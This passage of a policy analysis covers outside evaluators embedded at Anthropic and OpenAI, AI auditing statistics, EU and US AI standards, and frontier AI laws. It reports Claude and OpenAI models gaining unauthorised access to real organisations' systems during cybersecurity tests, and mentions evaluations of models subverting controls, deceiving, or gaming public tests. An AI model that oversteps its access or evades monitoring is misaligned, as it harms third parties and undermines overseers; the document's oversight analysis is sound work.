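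All these arrangements are weakest after an evaluator finds a problem. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, before any law requires it, a company could sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a system. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a contract. A more modest contract could require the company to answer each finding publicly by a fixed date and let the evaluator check the fix.

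### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic has largely done what Amodei promised with one evaluator, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators got less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

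These terms seem to have improved during negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews this late can still improve the next report, but they can't influence decisions the company made in August.

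OpenAI took longer and gave less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, and will set its own priorities within that run.

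The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. The work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives more of Apollo's terms, which appear alongside those of METR and Transluce below.

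| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and questions, and employees chosen by OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| **What the company can keep out of print** | Narrowly defined details | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential details, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
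| **What the evaluator can disclose about the limits** | That it disputes a redaction | How the limits affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and what difference that made |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction. It will have access to at least one such model, and companies often run their newest models internally before anyone outside has heard of them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors could know about a danger that the public doesn't.

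Conversations with staff are another weak point. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it can also keep an employee's bad news from being published. OpenAI also selects which employees are interviewed, so Apollo may not hear the bad news at all.

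Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. He is right so far, since Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI may still keep the promise, because it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Most evaluations don't examine whether a bad result changes anything.

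### When the outside tester makes the mistake

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies Anthropic's outside partner as Irregular, a firm that builds and runs cybersecurity tests.

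OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Irregular notified OpenAI, another customer, on 29 July of a similar incident, in which an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other AI companies' models in the same testing environment. Irregular paused the tests and began repairs.

Irregular was running tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, and had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms, but told CyberScoop that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI attributed its case to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, but promised to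 review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

Anthropic's attitude is better. A company can refuse to lend out a model without safeguards until a named person has confirmed that the test is sealed off. Apparently nobody at either firm had effectively done that job. The mistake also spread because several companies relied on the same contractor. As long as only a few firms can do this work, one firm's error can affect much of the industry, and companies that check only their own records may miss the pattern.

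### What an auditor's sample can miss

Anthropic's search illustrates how hard it is to find rare misbehaviour. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

An auditor who had read 3,000 of these runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six that showed trouble. The chance of missing any particular run is 1 − 3,000/141,006, or about 97.9%, so the chance of missing all six is about 0.979⁶, or 88%. If each incident had involved only one run, the auditor's chance of seeing any trouble would have been about 6%.

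The auditor would have had to read about 55,400 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six bad ones. At five minutes each, that is more than two years of full-time work for one person. If there had been only three bad runs, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000, and the auditor couldn't have known in advance how many there were.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the July search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, again in a test built by the same partner. Even an auditor who had read all 141,006 runs, rather than a sample, could not have found it. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. This is a small argument for outside review, since preparing for it exposed the gap before the reviewer had read anything.

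Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is moderately reassuring, because a method with only a 50% chance of catching each incident independently would find all four about 6% of the time. But incidents found in the first search may be easier to detect than others, and Claude may have the same blind spots as the Claude models whose transcripts it reviewed.

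Reading transcripts at random can't rule out missed incidents at this scale. If an auditor read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan didn't flag, and all were harmless, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 were bad. But some 470,000 could still be bad. She would do better to test the search itself. She could check that the company had included every relevant set of transcripts, add some invented incidents without telling the people who run the search, and count how many they caught. To do this, she needs access to the company's systems as well as a summary of the results.

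### California, Illinois and the White House

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but it doesn't require AI companies to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the state's attorney general.

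These are sensible rules, and the ban on auditing one's own work is especially useful because the same people often advise companies and assess them. It isn't clear whether the rule on financial interests covers ordinary audit fees. If it did, very few firms could do the work, so the rule is presumably meant for shareholdings and side contracts. In that case, a company could still choose and pay its own auditor.

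The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors. Those that show enough expertise can become Independent Verification Organizations, which must report their methods and funding sources every year. Companies have a modest reason to hire one because, if somebody sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could work well if courts look closely at what the auditor examined, but if they give credit for any audit, companies will buy the cheapest one.

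On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the requirements for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two opening dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, including placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

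Illinois has taken a more direct approach with SB 315, which provides for compulsory annual audits from 2028. This covers companies that would never volunteer for an audit, whereas California's laws mainly improve the audits of companies that do. The two approaches would work best together, because a compulsory audit by someone unqualified or too close to the company may be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems.

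The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

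This design is standard in banking and other regulated industries, and it has one advantage over the embedded pilots because someone inside the company must receive the findings and ensure that the company acts on them. But another analysis on Mondaq points out that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor must test or whether anyone publishes the results. It also names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as "self-policing", which is more accurate.

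On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that by 31 December 2026 the companies would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

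The dates are an improvement because a journalist can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But their order is odd, since a company could meet every deadline and still hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

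## Writing technical standards

A law can require "adequate safeguards", but an auditor can't check whether safeguards are adequate until somebody writes down a test. Suppose one company has its own staff attack a new model for two days, and another pays outsiders to attack its model for three weeks. Nobody gets dangerous help out of either model, and both companies call their safeguards adequate. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something. In this case, a standard could specify who attacks the model, for how long, what counts as dangerous help and how many successful attacks are too many.

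Those numbers are hard to choose. AISI got past the safeguards of every model it tried, so all of them would fail a standard that required unbreakable safeguards. A standard would have to specify how much effort a successful attack must take. If no outsider sets that level, the companies will set it themselves. Those that signed the White House accord have promised minimum standards for their own internal controls by the end of January 2027.

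The European Commission has good criteria for the standards it commissions. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, it said that requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Many documents called AI standards aren't written to meet these criteria.

### What counts as a standard

Four documents show the range.

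| Document | What it covers | What a company gets for following it |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** (December 2023), a management standard from two international standards bodies | How an organisation manages its work with AI | A certificate, if it passes a certifier's audit |
| **AI Risk Management Framework** (January 2023), from the US agency NIST | How to identify, measure and reduce an AI system's risks | Advice, but no certificate |
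| **EN 18286** (July 2026), a harmonised European standard | How a provider keeps high-risk AI systems in line with the EU's AI Act | A legal presumption that it meets one article of the Act |
| **General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** (July 2025), from experts appointed by the Commission | The Act's duties for companies that train general-purpose models | A recognised way to show compliance, if it signs |

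Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, rate people's creditworthiness or work as a safety component in a medical device. Article 17 requires their providers to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the systems.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the requirements of Article 17 of the AI Act, and concluded that the standard uses a different concept of risk and serves a different purpose. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, list the practical gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the Act's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and an organisation can select which of its controls to apply. A company could therefore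 be certified without having decided whom to notify when its AI system hurts someone. All three work for BSI, which sells certification, so they have an interest in companies needing both standards, but the gaps they list are specific enough for others to check.

### From request to legal presumption

Since 1985 EU lawmakers have often limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to private standards bodies. For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. EN 18286 is the first of the committee's standards for the AI Act to complete the whole standardisation procedure.

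| Step | What happens | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | May 2023, with a new version in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21's experts agree on a text | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national member | From autumn 2025 |
| Formal vote | National members approve or reject the text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard and then publish it | 12 July 2026 |
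| Citation | The Commission checks the text against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal | Effective 14 October 2026 |

The request date comes from a brief by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, and the vote date comes from CEN's status page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that once EN 18286 is cited, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with Article 17. A provider can use its own methods instead, but must then show that they are good enough. The presumption doesn't cover whether a provider's systems are accurate, secure or properly supervised, and JTC 21 is writing other standards on those subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims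 that the standard "changes everything". The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, before the first high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, but the drafts in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which deals with logging, went out for enquiry only in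 May 2026, leaving little time to meet even the new target.

The EU amended the law to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, and late standards were a major cause. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. Most high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. In the recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), lawmakers blame the late standards for making compliance harder than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

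Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. This was the right choice. If the duties had to wait for the standards, anyone on JTC 21 who disliked the Act could delay it by prolonging the drafting.

### How far models move while a committee works

Suppose a standard takes three years to write, and the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. That length would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when the committee first met, they could do 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, when it finished.

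This result depends heavily on the doubling time. The length would grow about 35-fold in three years if it doubled every seven months, and about 4,100-fold if it doubled every three. The calculation also assumes a steady rate. Researchers usually count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, and they mostly measure software tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about reliability or other kinds of work.

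Writing a standard can take longer than the three years assumed here. EN 18286 took 41 months from the first request to citation. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that an average European standard takes around six years, and that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce this to four. At one doubling every four months, that would mean 12 doublings during drafting instead of 18. This would be a big improvement, but models would still become 4,096 times as capable by this measure before the committee finished.

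The example leaves out that committees can revise a draft while they work on it, so the time between the final text and the day companies must comply matters more. For EN 18286, the first high-risk duties begin nearly 18 months after the vote ends. That is enough time for between four and five doublings, or about a 20-fold increase.

Some parts of a standard go out of date more slowly than others. A rule that a named person must approve each release could last for decades. But suppose a standard exempted models that can't complete two-hour tasks. The successors of a model that manages 15-minute tasks today would pass that limit within a year. Models of a kind the committee had considered harmless would then lose their exemption, or need safeguards that nobody had yet specified.

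### Ways to keep up

Writing a code of practice instead of a standard can save time. The EU's code took about ten months, far less than any of JTC 21's standards, but part of the work was only postponed. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company manages the risk of large-scale harm. The company has to divide up four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this works. The report analyses those words as a lawyer would analyse a statute and ends with a checklist.

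When technology is changing fast, a vague code followed by a checklist a year later is probably better than a precise standard that comes too late to prevent harm. Another weakness of codes is that companies can refuse to sign them, as Meta did with the EU's code in July 2025, though they then have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

Committees can also write standards that set processes instead of thresholds, as they did with EN 18286. A requirement to test every model before release and record the results doesn't go out of date when models improve. However, a company could follow it and still release a dangerous model. A good compromise is to make the company set its own limit in advance and stop if a test result exceeds it. An auditor can check whether the company obeyed the limit, and a government testing institute can say publicly whether the limit was too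 lax.

Scheduled revision would keep the thresholds up to date. Under the emergency measures, if a draft standard skipped its formal vote, JTC 21 is to start on the next version immediately after publication. Frequent revision is expensive, though, because companies have to change their procedures, auditors have to retrain, and the Commission has to review and cite each new version. It would be cheaper to keep the main text stable and put the tests and numbers in an annex that a smaller group updates every six months. That group would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because it would make the decisions that matter most to companies.

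The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. This power is useful even if the Commission never uses it, because a committee that delays risks losing control of the text.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the text. Taking part is slow and expensive. An expert who worked on EN 18286 one day a week from the first request to citation would have spent more than 150 working days on it. A large AI company can easily spare someone for that long, but a charity with five employees would struggle to do so.

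To make standard-setting more balanced, the EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. This has to cover their work on standards for every industry, and the trade unions' share is only €366,000. The funding does give the organisations some influence. The small business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. But the environmental organisation seems only to follow the work from a distance.

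It is hard to say how much influence AI companies have over AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate standard-setting. This complaint led the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, to open an inquiry, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The Commission replied that it has no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients, and the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

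To prove that companies had weakened a standard, someone would need more than a reliable headcount. They would have to trace who proposed each change and whether it made the requirements easier to meet. The minutes might show this, but they aren't public. There is good evidence that companies have easier access to the committee, but no public evidence of which clauses they changed. The emergency measures probably made access less equal, because the small drafting group consisted of experts who were already active, and active experts tend to be those whose employers could afford their participation.

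The Commission gives two reasons for the secrecy. CEN and CENELEC sell standards, so publishing preparatory documents could harm their business. And applying the strict rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude people who work for AI providers, who know the technology best. That second reason supports allowing company experts, but it is a weak case for hiding who employs them, because JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and make consultants name their clients without excluding anyone.

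Anjinho wasn't satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the EU's highest court had required public access to finished harmonised standards but hadn't decided whether the public could see minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, though an ombudsman can't force it to do so (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

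Governments compete for influence over standards too. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports a November 2026 press conference at which Chinese officials announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on AI data quality developed under Chinese leadership. The officials called the standard an important technical basis for assessing compliance with EU requirements. Companies that follow it would be legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers only if the European Commission also cited it for the Act.

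### NIST and the missing standard on loss of control

NIST's AI documents have no comparable legal effect under federal law, and companies can ignore them. In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of guidance on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. A year later its testing centre, CAISI, published draft practices for automated tests of language models and asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February 2026 CAISI announced an initiative on standards for agents. CAISI had identified the right subject months before the summer's incidents, but it had a small budget and had to fit this work around its testing. Guidance on how to run a test also doesn't define what result is good enough.

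MeriTalk reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would require NIST to develop ways to attack and defend AI systems in tests, and standards for detecting AI-generated content. But the bill's sponsors intend the standards to be voluntary.

No harmonised European standard yet specifically addresses loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. EN 18286 covers quality management, and the drafts that follow it cover subjects such as logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. These could help with agents that act outside their scope, but they are written for high-risk systems, and a coding agent inside an AI company usually isn't one. Naderi and colleagues estimate that providers of other systems could apply only about 47% of EN 18286's clauses as they stand. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% would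 have no real content.

The EU's code of practice includes loss of control among the risks that companies with the most capable models must assess, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. A World Internet Conference study found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable national arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems are permitted to do and controlling their deployment.

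The incidents of 2026 suggest that a first standard on agents could require a named person to approve any internet access before each test, and monitoring to raise an alarm within minutes, rather than after three days as at AISI. An outsider could check the monitoring by secretly opening an unauthorised route and timing how long it took someone to stop an agent that used it. These rules don't depend on how long a task the model can complete, so they would remain useful as models improve.

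It would be much harder to set a limit on how often a model may act outside its scope. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor in AISI's exercise but better in OpenAI's own tests. A shared exercise would make such results comparable, but if its details were public, a company could train its model to behave well in that exercise and nowhere else. The standard would therefore have to define the type of exercise and leave the details to a tester who keeps them secret. Companies would have to trust that tester to make the exercise equally hard for all of them.

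## Passing binding laws

A statute binds every company it covers, unlike the White House accord and most technical standards. By December 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws for frontier models, and Australia had proposed one. The US Congress had passed none, although most of the companies concerned are American.

### Which companies to cover

A law on frontier AI needs a test that separates a few AI companies from thousands of ordinary software firms. Legislators can base the test on capability, computing power or revenue.

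Computing power is easier to use than capability in deciding which models a law covers. Capability matters most, because it determines the harm a model could cause, but nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it, and a company could dispute the test results. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). A company plans its training runs, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply to it, but outsiders usually have to estimate how many operations it used.

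A computing threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover such models for about nine months after that.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), the main federal bill, has the same threshold as California and handles this problem badly. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold every two years, taking advances in efficiency into account, but could only raise it. Cheaper chips may be a reason to raise the threshold, since more companies with unremarkable models will cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

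SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups. New York's bill originally based its threshold on computing costs, but lawmakers agreed to change this when the governor signed it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

However, revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that raised $3 billion, trained a model above the computing threshold and earned $100 million a year wouldn't have to publish a safety framework in either state. The FRONTIER Act would cover it, because the Act's "large" tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a company that had no revenue and used its model only for its own research would fall outside that tier too.

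The best design is probably a computing threshold that applies by default, plus a regulator who can add dangerous models below it and exempt harmless ones above it. The EU AI Act comes closest to this. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, but its provider can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

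### What to require

Publication is the easiest duty to impose. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Publication lets outsiders compare companies and see when one breaks its commitments. But each company writes its own framework and can be penalised for breaking it, so it has a reason to keep the framework vague. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements.

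Incident reporting gives a government information that companies may not want to publish, but only if the law defines incidents well. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and no one was killed or injured, the company might have no duty under this law to report the theft.

Loss of control also has to cause death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control, which is a major improvement.

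Audits let a government check a company's claims about itself. Illinois will require them from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them every year for large developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, whose assessors could see unredacted records at any time.

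Those assessors would apply a lenient standard. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so an assessor could approve the model if its expected benefits were $2 billion. Much of the benefit would go to the company and its customers, but other people could bear most of the damage, and a limit on the risk itself would protect them better.

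The strictest option is to make companies get permission. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the US regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. His essay, which Anthropic published with a legislative proposal, calls for compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

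The duty to get permission is the only one of these duties that reliably stops a dangerous model before people use it. But it requires a regulator that understands the tests and can finish them quickly, and it gives officials a way to punish companies they dislike. Amodei therefore wants safeguards against political favouritism. The administration's treatment of Anthropic and of CAISI's first choice of director suggests such favouritism is a realistic worry.

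### When duties begin, and who receives the reports

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Newsom signed it (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The short delay was reasonable because the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily. New York allowed about a year from signature, which gives the state time to set up a new office.

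That office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay the office's costs. This protects it from annual budget fights, but the office will have to avoid becoming too friendly with the companies that fund it. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which knows about disasters but has less reason to know about AI. In both states, the attorney general brings cases against companies that break the law.

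Australian ministers announced a proposal on 10 November to create a specialised regulator, which would get technical advice from the country's AI Safety Institute. This is the best of the three arrangements if the government pays for enough experts. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal, which has no draft legislation yet.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Australia, proposal |
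|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | No date |
| **Who is covered** | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500m revenue | Same thresholds as California | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia, with no threshold yet |
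| **Main duties** | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | Similar to California's, plus a filing every two years and a share of the office's costs | Secure models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish frameworks, follow updated rules |
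| **Who is in charge** | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Office in the financial regulator and attorney general | A new regulator |
| **What it leaves out** | Compulsory outside audits, approval before release | Audits, approval, minimum quality for frameworks, most incidents without injury | The same gaps as California, plus whistleblower protections | Incident definition, size of penalties, protection for companies that report, any mention of approval |

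A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing with the state. This is a little like needing a licence, but the state doesn't assess whether the model is safe. The company only has to identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, and pay its share. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped the outside audit requirements and whistleblower protections that were in earlier versions of the bill.

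Australia's proposal is the most ambitious of the four because companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models. However, the government hasn't decided what access the evaluators would get.

### The American deadlock

In the United States, the debate over what a frontier AI law should require has become mixed with a debate over who may pass one. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The technology industry has sought preemption for years, but its first major attempt failed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

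President Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also restricted some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" laws. The order exempted laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

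A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. But the administration has had some success with pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had a Republican sponsor and had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. In May, while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

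Congress could settle the matter, and two representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried. Their 269-page draft, released in June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

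The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, has a narrower clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states couldn't impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law as the kind of state laws the clause targets.

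The sponsors want to avoid differing state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made the same case and warned that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue based on the association's own assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

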